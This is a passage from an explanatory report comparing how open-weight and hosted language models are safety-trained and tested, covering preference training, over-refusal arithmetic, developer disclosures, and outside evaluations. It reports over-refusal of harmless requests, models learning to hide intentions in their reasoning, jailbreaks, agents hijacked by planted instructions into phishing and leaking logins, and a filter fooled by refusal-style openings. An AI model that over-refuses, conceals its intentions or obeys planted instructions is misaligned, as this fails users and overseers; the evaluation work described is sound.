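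- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A large β keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and a small one lets it move further away.
- σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming one half.

Suppose a prompt asks for a nerve agent recipe, the preferred answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer is the recipe. At the start, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the recipe, the bracket comes to about 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. Training continues in that direction over many thousands of pairs, and each pair changes the model less as the gap between its two answers widens. The procedure is not specific to safety. It can also make answers clearer or friendlier, and it affects how truthful and even-handed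 they are.

Reinforcement learning takes a longer route. The developer uses the raters' choices to train a separate reward model that gives any answer a score, r. The language model then writes new answers, and training tries to make this as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The first term rewards answers that the reward model scores highly, and the second penalizes drift from the frozen copy. Without this penalty, the model may learn odd phrasings that score highly but aren't good answers. The advantage over fixed pairs is that the model learns from its own latest mistakes. A developer can add new jailbreaks during training and reward the model for resisting them, though this takes more computing power and depends on a sound reward model.

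In both kinds of preference training, the model has to infer the policy from many separate judgements. A newer approach teaches the rules directly to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The developer first gives a model the policy and a request, and prompts it to reason about which rule applies. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developer discards the poor ones. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the good examples with the policy deleted from the prompt, so that the model has to recall the rules. A round of reinforcement learning follows, in which a grader with access to the policy scores the final answers.

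This should help most with disguised requests. If someone asks for a poison recipe in Morse code, a model that has only learned what harmful requests usually look like may not recognise it. A model that reasons can decode the message and then check it against the policy. It can also recognise when the policy allows an alarming question. On a downloaded copy, however, the user also controls the reasoning and can write its opening lines to say that the request is fine.

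Whether filtering makes refusals harder to teach depends on the type of filter. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens declined about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model whose training data had whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think refusal is easy to learn when it only requires telling familiar material from unfamiliar. Their filtered models distinguished poorly between branches of medicine, so a developer could not expect such a model to discuss neurology but decline questions about infectious disease.

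### The arithmetic of over-refusal

Harmful requests are usually a small minority, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people. If a service received 100,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful, and its model refused 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the others, it would make 95 correct refusals and 1,998 mistaken ones. Fewer than one in twenty refusals would be correct.

The developer might respond by making the model stricter or by making it better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The table adds an invented example of each.

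| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 5 |
| Stricter model | 99% | 3% | 99 | 2,997 | 1 |
| More discerning model | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 50 | 5 |

The stricter model prevents four more harmful answers but wrongly refuses 999 more requests, or about 250 for each harmful answer prevented. That trade-off is worthwhile if the four answers would have helped someone make a nerve agent, but not if they were tasteless jokes, so a sensible policy sets a different level of caution for each subject. The third row uses Meta's estimate for Llama 2 on ordinary requests, which suggests that a low rate of wrong refusals is achievable for everyday questions. Harmless questions that contain alarming words are harder to handle, and the people most likely to ask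 them are nurses, crime novelists and security staff, whose work brings them close to forbidden subjects.

Training can reduce the problem by pairing similarly worded questions, such as one about killing a computer process and one about killing a person, and rewarding the model for treating them differently. Adding only harmful examples tends to make the problem worse, because the model can do well on them by reacting to single words.

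The 95% figure also overstates the model's protection against a persistent user. If each rewording of a harmful request had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

### Training against tampering

Ordinary safety training prepares a model for difficult prompts, while tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare it for people who change its weights. *DETER* (2026) describes the approach as optimising a model against simulated attackers who fine-tune it. In a typical design, the developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material, and measures how much it has learned. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while continuing to train it on ordinary tasks to keep it useful,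 and repeats the cycle many times. *DETER* applies a related idea during pretraining, using the dangerous documents that a filter would have removed to make the finished model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

In tamper-resistant training, the simulated attacker can try only the attacks that the developer thought of and had the resources to run. Current versions of this training do not reliably withstand real attackers, who can choose other data, change the settings or train for longer. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so these techniques can at most make harmful fine-tuning too laborious to be worthwhile.

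## How practices differ between developers

Some developers use several of these methods and explain how, while others publish a model with almost no account of its safety training. Releases can be compared on six points: whether the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse, also published the base weights, supplied a separate filter model, reported how well the safeguards worked, and tested the model with its refusals removed.

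A developer that does not say whether it tested a model before release may still have done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. DeepSeek has not said publicly whether it commissioned any, so nobody outside the company knows.

In the table, "no" means that the developer did not do something, and "not reported" means that the developer's documents don't include an answer or that outsiders who searched them didn't give one. "Likely" means that the model refused most harmful requests when outsiders tested it, which suggests safety training but doesn't prove it. A dash means only that the table's sources don't settle the question, and the developer may have answered it elsewhere.

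| Developer and model | Dangerous data filtered | Refusals trained | Base weights published | Own filter model | Safeguard results reported | Tested with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes, weapons material | Yes | No | Yes, gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No, suggests Llama Guard | Yes | Yes |
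| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | –, but the data are public | Yes | Yes | Yes, WildGuard | Yes | – |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, hacking material | Likely, judging by the earlier Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.5 | – | Likely | – | Yes, Qwen3Guard | – | – |
| Google, Gemma 4 | – | – | – | Yes, ShieldGemma | – | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | – | Yes for Llama 2 | Yes for Llama 2 | Yes, Llama Guard | Not reported under Meta's own framework | – |
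| Mistral AI, Mistral Large 3 | – | Unclear | – | Yes, Shieldstral | – | Not reported |
| DeepSeek, V4 | – | Likely | – | – | – | Not reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | – | Likely | – | – | Not reported | Not reported for GLM-5 |

Data filtering is the hardest practice to compare, because even the developers that mention it give few details. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says only that data processing "may include" filtering for safety or other purposes. (A model card is a developer's description of a model's training, tests and limits.) In *Inkling*, the programmer Willison (2026) called the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying document on training data. Thinking Machines gave more detail about testing, naming four outside organisations that examined Inkling before release and the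 subject each one covered, including eating disorders and sabotage.

Separate filter models are more common. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists filters from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, among others, most of them small enough to run beside a larger model. Most of these filters have a fixed set of risk categories, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets the user define new ones and explains its verdicts. One company's filter can screen another company's model, so it matters less if a developer has no filter of its own. Thinking Machines recommends Meta's Llama Guard for this reason.

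A filter model can also help with safety training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which Alibaba's researchers had a small Qwen model write eight answers to each of many harmful prompts. They discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since these gave the model no difference in safety to learn from. They then used reinforcement learning on the rest, with the filter judging the answers. They used two other models to judge the result, because a model can learn to score well with one grader without becoming safer. The experiment does not establish that Alibaba trained its larger Qwen models this way.

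### gpt-oss: a documented procedure

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had built for its hosted model GPT-4o. In post-training, it used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse a wide range of requests and resist jailbreaks.

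OpenAI also trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, using examples it collected in which these messages conflicted. A company that hosts gpt-oss can set rules in a system message, a business renting the model can add a developer message, and a member of the public types a user message. Without a ranking, the business or the user could override the host's rules. In one test, the system message forbade the model to write "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get the model to write it anyway.

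OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models' results with those of o4-mini, which it hosted at the time. On its standard set of forbidden requests, both models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, but OpenAI's recent models all do so well on this set that it hardly distinguishes them. On a harder set of long, realistic conversations, the gpt-oss models tended to do significantly better than o4-mini, although the smaller one did worse on requests about violence and illegal acts. Known jailbreaks worked about equally well on all three models.

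The gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at following the system message when the user contradicted it. This weakness matters more in an open-weight model, because a company running its own copy may have little protection beyond the instructions in its system message. OpenAI points out that such a company can fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreaks it encounters, but that takes more skill than writing a prompt.

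OpenAI decided not to reward or penalise the models' written reasoning directly, because its earlier research found that a model trained that way can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Developers can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it may contain text that breaks OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI warns them not to show it to users unfiltered.

This account is detailed by industry standards, but readers cannot verify much of it. OpenAI does not say how much text its filters removed and has not published the safety examples. It also ran the comparisons itself and included only its own models. It was more open about criticism. Outside experts who reviewed its tests of a version of gpt-oss with refusals removed made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 and described the three it had declined that the experts considered urgent.

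### GLM-5.2: a strong model with no safeguard results

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and promoted it as the strongest open model on standard coding tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares CAISI's measurements with those Z.ai had reported. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to agent hijacking, or safeguards against misuse. Agent hijacking means planting malicious instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads. This is a practical concern for GLM-5.2 because it was marketed for its ability to carry out long tasks alone.

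Z.ai may have done safety training despite the missing results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. According to evidence from the Future of Life Institute, the previous version, GLM-5.1, refused 94% of the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench, all of which a model should refuse, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, GLM-5.1 scored only 0.46 out of 1, the lowest of eight models. Together, the scores suggest that GLM-5.1 refused too many harmless requests. A clinic or a security firm would want to know this before building on the model, and Z.ai could have measured it at little expense.

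Z.ai reported that the earlier GLM-5 solved 43.2% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real open-source software. It presented the score as evidence of skill and did not discuss the hacking risk. A developer that treats such a score as a warning also has to ask questions such as whether the model would use this skill for an anonymous user and what it could do if it did not refuse requests.

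The company is open in some respects. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and it has since helped write the risk framework by Tse, Galeev and colleagues. A framework describes what a developer should do before publishing weights, but only results for a particular model can show whether the developer did it.

### OLMo: data that others can inspect

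The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo models together with the training code and data, including the examples used for safety training. Outside researchers can search the pretraining text for material on pathogens, count the safety examples that concern weapons or self-harm, and check whether the safety examples include harmless requests that contain alarming words. A well-equipped laboratory could also retrain the model without the safety examples to measure their effect. Researchers who want to check OpenAI's account of gpt-oss can only test the finished model.

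*Olmo 3* (2025) reports results from several safety tests, including jailbreaks. Ai2 counts refusing a harmless request as an error, so a model cannot get full marks by refusing everything. Ai2 grades the answers with WildGuard, a filter model with 7 billion parameters.

Outsiders have since found a weakness in WildGuard by examining its public training data, WildGuardMix. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) counts 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in the dataset, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". Each label is reasonable by itself, but together they can lead the classifier to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that an answer is safe. It might then pass an answer that begins with an apology but goes on to give the harmful information. On the paper's measure of sensitivity to refusal wording, WildGuard scored 37.72%, the highest of the filters tested, compared with 0.71%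 in a control condition.

Some of Olmo 3's safety scores may therefore be too high, by an amount that depends on how often the model mixes refusal phrases with real help. The paper did not examine this. Alibaba's Qwen experiment also used WildGuard, but alongside a second judge, which gives some protection against this error. Researchers could trace the weakness to its likely source because the dataset was public. They could not do the same for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or Qwen3Guard, because the developers of those models used training data that was wholly or partly in-house.

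Publishing safety training data makes a developer's safety work easier to check but does not improve it. A developer that publishes all of its safety examples may still have used very few.

### What the hosted models add

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also train their hosted models to refuse harmful requests, and can run filters and monitoring around those models. In its comparison, CAISI tested the hosted Claude and GPT models with the same filters the public gets, and tested GLM-5.2 without filters to match a self-hosted copy.

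A company that hosts its model can also repair its defences after release. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets past its filters for dangerous biology on many different questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's test questions about biological risk. Such rewards make more sense for hosted models, because the company can block the method for every user, whereas a developer of open weights could use the discovery only to improve its next model or its filter.

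Some proprietary developers also test models with protections removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4.7 without the training that makes the model avoid harm, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less. Google gave outside testers Gemini 3.1 Pro with its external filters switched off, which is a weaker test because the model itself is still trained to refuse. These tests estimate the harm a hosted model could do if a user defeated its safeguards or a thief stole its weights, whereas for an open-weight model they estimate what any competent user can do on the day of release.

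Keeping the weights private does not guarantee this level of care. In its card for the hosted Grok 4.1, xAI assigned the model no risk level and named no outside testers.

Meta's practice differed between two of its releases. Özcan and colleagues observed that Meta published no assessment under its own safety framework when it released Llama 4 in 2025. For Muse Spark, a later model whose weights it did not release, Meta published an extensive assessment, tested a version without refusals, and concluded that the model reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons until Meta added safeguards. Meta may take more care with hosted models, or the change may have little to do with the weights, because Muse Spark came after California had begun to require large developers to publish summaries of such assessments.

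### Two indices and what they measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, ranging from training data and energy use to a model's effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the team made the indicators stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

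In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies with open-weight flagship models did better as a group than the eight others in every part of the index. The published group averages imply about 50 points for the open developers and 35 for the closed ones, although two of the open developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26. The three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to businesses, and two of them publish weights. Without those three, both groups average about 30. The apparent advantage of open developers therefore comes from a few companies whose customers probably demand documentation.

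This index provides little information about the safety training of current open-weight models. Wan and colleagues scored OpenAI on o3 rather than gpt-oss, scored DeepSeek on R1, and left out Ai2, Moonshot, Thinking Machines and Z.ai. The index also partly measures a company's willingness to take part. Companies that wrote their own reports for it scored considerably higher than those for which Wan and colleagues collected the information.

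The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 covers safety more directly. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Their average grades follow, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall score | Weights of the assessed flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Kept private |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Kept private |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Kept private |
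| Meta | 1.32 | Kept private |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Kept private |
| xAI | 0.65 | Kept private |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Published |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Published |

The four highest-scoring companies all keep the weights of their best models private, and the two lowest-scoring companies release theirs. But Z.ai scored slightly higher than Alibaba and clearly higher than xAI, so the ranking does not always follow release type.

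The grades also cover much more than safety training, including whistleblower policies, military contracts, strategies for controlling future AI, and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. One indicator counts publishing weights as a weakness because users can fine-tune the safeguards away, but another gives credit for weights that people can run privately. The experts chose their own weighting within each area. They relied mainly on what companies disclose, so they could not always distinguish poor safety work from poor reporting, and the Future of Life Institute could not verify the companies' claims.

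The index's numerical evidence should also be read carefully. One of its sources is HELM Safety, which averages five tests. On one of these, a multiple-choice social bias test called BBQ, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.14. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33, and such low scores suggest that the grading software failed to read the answers. Gemini's published average of 0.87 is correct only if its zero is left out, whereas Mistral's 0.67 includes its 0.14. Leaving out Mistral's BBQ score too would raise its average to about 0.81. Mistral would probably still rank low, since it also refused only 40% of the AIR-Bench prompts, but its gap with Gemini on HELM Safety would mostly disappear.

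### Open against closed, or developer against developer

Safeguards inside the model differ more, and more consistently, between individual developers than between open and closed models. OpenAI and Thinking Machines published weights and still reported safeguard results and tests without refusals, while xAI kept Grok's weights private and reported less. Open and closed models also overlap in behaviour. In Thinking Machines' own comparison, its open-weight Inkling resisted 78% of a set of adversarial requests and DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro resisted 36%, while the hosted Claude Fable 5 resisted 96% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%.

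Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep system-level safeguards around every copy. Among the strongest models, published testing also tends to be more thorough for proprietary models than for open-weight ones, since the companies with the most thorough published testing mostly keep their best models private. Publishing weights does not seem to cause that gap, because OpenAI applied much of its usual procedure to gpt-oss. But gpt-oss and Inkling were not the most capable models of their time, so they don't show whether a developer would do the same work, and still publish the weights, for a model whose tests revealed serious new dangers.

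## Testing the model as users receive it

Outsiders can check a developer's safeguards without the developer's help by sending harmful requests to the released model and grading the replies. The tests described here leave the weights unchanged, so they measure what a customer or someone with a fresh download would encounter, before anyone has removed the refusals.

### How a safeguard test works

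A tester starts with a list of requests that a safe model should refuse. Choosing them is hard in subjects such as hacking, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. CAISI, the US government's testing body, gave each of its hacking requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The tester sends each request as it is and usually sends it again with a jailbreak. A second language model often grades the replies because there can be thousands.

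A jailbroken model sometimes agrees to help but gives an answer too vague to use. CAISI therefore used a grader model to judge whether each reply fully complied, and also measured how many of the keywords expected for that question the reply contained. Neither measure establishes that an answer is correct.

A full test also checks for over-refusal. CAISI reported no such check for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, although the previous version, GLM-5.1, had scored poorly on one.

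### Three comparisons, three questions

A test of one model means little without another model for comparison, and the result depends heavily on the system each model runs in.

| Comparison | What the tester runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with weights | Both models without filters | Which developer built stronger safeguards into its model? |
| Service with service | Both hosted products with their usual filters | Which product gives its users fewer harmful answers? |
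| Service with bare weights | A hosted product with its filters, and a downloaded copy with none | How much easier is it to misuse the downloaded copy than the hosted product? |

Suppose a hosted model and a downloaded model each answer 20 of 100 harmful requests, and the hosting company adds a filter that blocks 90% of its model's harmful answers. The hosted service then delivers 2 harmful answers, while the downloaded model delivers 20. The tenfold gap comes from the filter, not from better safety training. It would still matter to a company deciding whether to run its own copy, or to a criminal choosing a tool.

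Anyone with enough hardware can compare two open-weight models without filters. Doing the same with a proprietary model requires the developer to switch its filters off. CAISI has tested Claude and GPT models with their filters off, but only to measure their abilities. It left the filters on for its safeguard tests.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's safeguard tests of July 2026 compared American hosted services with Chinese models run from downloaded weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as services, including any subject-specific filters the companies use. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own hosted service for GLM-5.2 might give different results.

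The hacking test had 30 single-message requests about planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it, and that jailbreak tended to make the replies less detailed. Because each request counts for more than three percentage points, the test can distinguish a model that refuses most requests from one that refuses few, but it can't reliably rank models with similarly high refusal rates.

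CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The tasks use recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

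The two results are compatible because the 30 requests stated a criminal purpose and the ExploitBench tasks did not. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. This gap is serious because a criminal can leave out the purpose, and it is hard to close because security staff write exploits too. The ten tasks are also a small sample, all from one piece of software. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none in ten.

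GLM-5.2 attempted more than it could complete. On the full ExploitBench test, it reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both tested with their filters off.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did. Filters on the American models may account for some or all of this difference, so it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI did. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models. Because that comparison is between the weights alone, it suggests that Z.ai built in stronger refusals than its Chinese competitors did.

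To test for agent hijacking, CAISI had each model work as an office assistant in a simulated workspace and hid malicious instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. It tried 31 publicly available attacks with four malicious goals. For every combination of model, goal and hiding place, it first used a separate set of scenarios to find the best attack, as a real attacker might. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

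CAISI then used an automated system that kept revising its attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American ones. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. This is still the most reassuring result in the assessment for a business that runs its own copy of the model, because the business has no reason to remove the safeguard.

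### DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

CAISI's earlier results for Chinese models were much worse. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that under a common jailbreak the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow planted instructions than those built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

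OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight, like DeepSeek's models, so these figures compare countries rather than types of release. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. CAISI could have done this only with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the others. The American average may therefore mix hosted and downloaded models.

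CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to a White House plan that directed it to assess Chinese models. In NIST's announcement, the US Commerce Secretary described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". But CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 ten months later suggest that it doesn't rate models poorly just because they are Chinese. The two evaluations used different models and attacks, so their results don't measure how much Chinese safety training improved in between.

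In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. K3 was tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

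The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps with their filters switched off, so the comparison measures ability and doesn't show whether the public versions would have refused. The institutes first published their findings four days before the planned release of K3's weights, and didn't say whether any of Moonshot's own filters were running.

### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital room

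Government testers examine a few models closely, whereas Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models on a single task in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The model received 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, giving one patient another's medicine or displaying private records on the television. For each instruction, it could refuse or plan actions from a list of 11 robot skills. GPT-5.4 judged whether the response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

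The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models. The researchers reached the proprietary models through the companies' programming interfaces and ran the open-weight models locally, so they too compared services with model weights alone. They did not measure how any filters affected the results.

Some of the instructions test judgement more than willingness to do harm. In one, the robot is told to raise the oxygen supply from a life-support machine at once, which could sound like an urgent request from a nurse. Most model families did worst on plausible instructions like this and on delays to emergency care, and better on theft and damage to hospital equipment. The results may not apply to weapons or hacking, which developers' safety training covers more directly.

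The researchers also rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one. Across all 72 models, those that violated the principles less often did not refuse more of the harmless instructions, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain the main result. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the models with fewer violations did refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

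Nakao and Takemoto then tried a simple safeguard on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, adding reminders to behave responsibly before and after the instruction. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%. Mistral's safety prompt had done much better on the company's own 175 questions, which suggests that a hospital could not assume such a prompt would work with its own model and tasks.

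### Age, size and developer

The open-weight models that researchers test come mostly from a few companies and are often older or much smaller than the proprietary models. Any of these differences could produce a gap in safety that has little to do with publishing the weights.

Newer models in the hospital test committed fewer violations, in both the open-weight and the proprietary group. The worst proprietary model was an early one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a violation rate of 93.3%. But when the researchers plotted violations against release date, the line for proprietary models was lower throughout, so age doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups.

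Larger open-weight models also did better. Nakao and Takemoto estimated the effects of size and age together for 45 of the open-weight models, which had an average violation rate of 69.2%. The estimated rate was 10.5 percentage points lower for models one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) and 13 points lower for models one standard deviation newer. By these estimates, an open-weight model one standard deviation larger and newer than average would have a violation rate of about 46%, roughly halfway between the 69.2% average and the proprietary median of 23.7%.

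This calculation is inconclusive. The proprietary companies don't publish their models' sizes, so nobody can match the two groups properly. The smallest open-weight model in the study had 0.6 billion parameters, and a company would be unlikely to sell a model that small as its main product.

The mix of developers explains only part of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. Meta's Llama family made up 17 of the 46 open-weight models and had the highest average violation rate, 80.7%. Without Llama, the open-weight average falls to about 62%, compared with about 28% for proprietary models, both calculated from the published figures. The 46 also seem to include 14 models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, but this fine-tuning made no consistent difference to violations.

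Google makes both the proprietary Gemini and the open-weight Gemma, which allows a comparison within one company. Gemini models averaged 28% and Gemma models 64.4%. Google's general attitude to safety can't explain that difference, but model size might, because the Gemma group included models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Google may also train the two families differently or filter requests to Gemini.

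A Chinese open-weight model and an American proprietary one may be at different stages of development even if they were released in the same month. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months in overall ability. It is not known whether Chinese developers' safety training lags by a similar amount.

### When a weak model looks safe

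Agents are even harder to compare, because carrying out a harmful task takes skill as well as willingness. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. They ran 1,998 tests in which an outsider planted malicious instructions and 1,878 in which the user was the attacker. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieved the malicious goal. They also measured how many of 2,806 ordinary tasks each agent completed. The framework in the table is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how the model may use them.

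| Framework | Model | Planted instructions succeeded | Malicious user succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
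| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appears safer than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the same framework, but it completed little more than a third of the ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that it complied with most attacks but often failed to complete them. When the user was the attacker, it achieved a larger share of the malicious goals than of the ordinary tasks, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

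The results for particular kinds of work are less clear. In telecommunications, gpt-oss-120b completed 65% of ordinary tasks, nearly as many as GPT-5.4's 71.8%. Planted instructions succeeded against it 53.1% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.4, which supports the view that a more capable gpt-oss would be easier to exploit. But in office workflows, gpt-oss-120b completed 56.8% of ordinary tasks and planted instructions succeeded only 7.2% of the time, so lack of skill can't fully explain the low rate.

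Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw reduced the success rate of malicious users by 20 percentage points without any change to the model, so a fair comparison between models has to keep the framework the same. Within OpenClaw, malicious users succeeded 59.6% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 38.6% with GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's model came out about four months later, so its higher rate isn't due to its being older. For attacks through planted instructions, the gap between the two models was only 6 percentage points.

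Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are more vulnerable to misuse by their own users. But they tested only two open models, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, did better on this measure than both proprietary models tested in the same framework. Their results are better evidence about DeepSeek V4 Pro than about open models in general.

The percentages also do not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. The researchers kept attacks that had already worked on a test agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and then tried them on the other agents. This selection probably puts other GPT models at a disadvantage. When the researchers gave the agents the malicious goals directly, without a specially designed attack, almost all refused.

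### One model with and without its provider's guardrails

Testing one model in two settings avoids comparing models that differ in age, size or developer. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to design and run such a test of V4 Pro 0813, the version DeepSeek released in August 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the results. The consultancy agreed its fee in advance and says that DeepSeek could not revise or block the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the consultancy carried out 36 evaluations: 16 of ability, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack.

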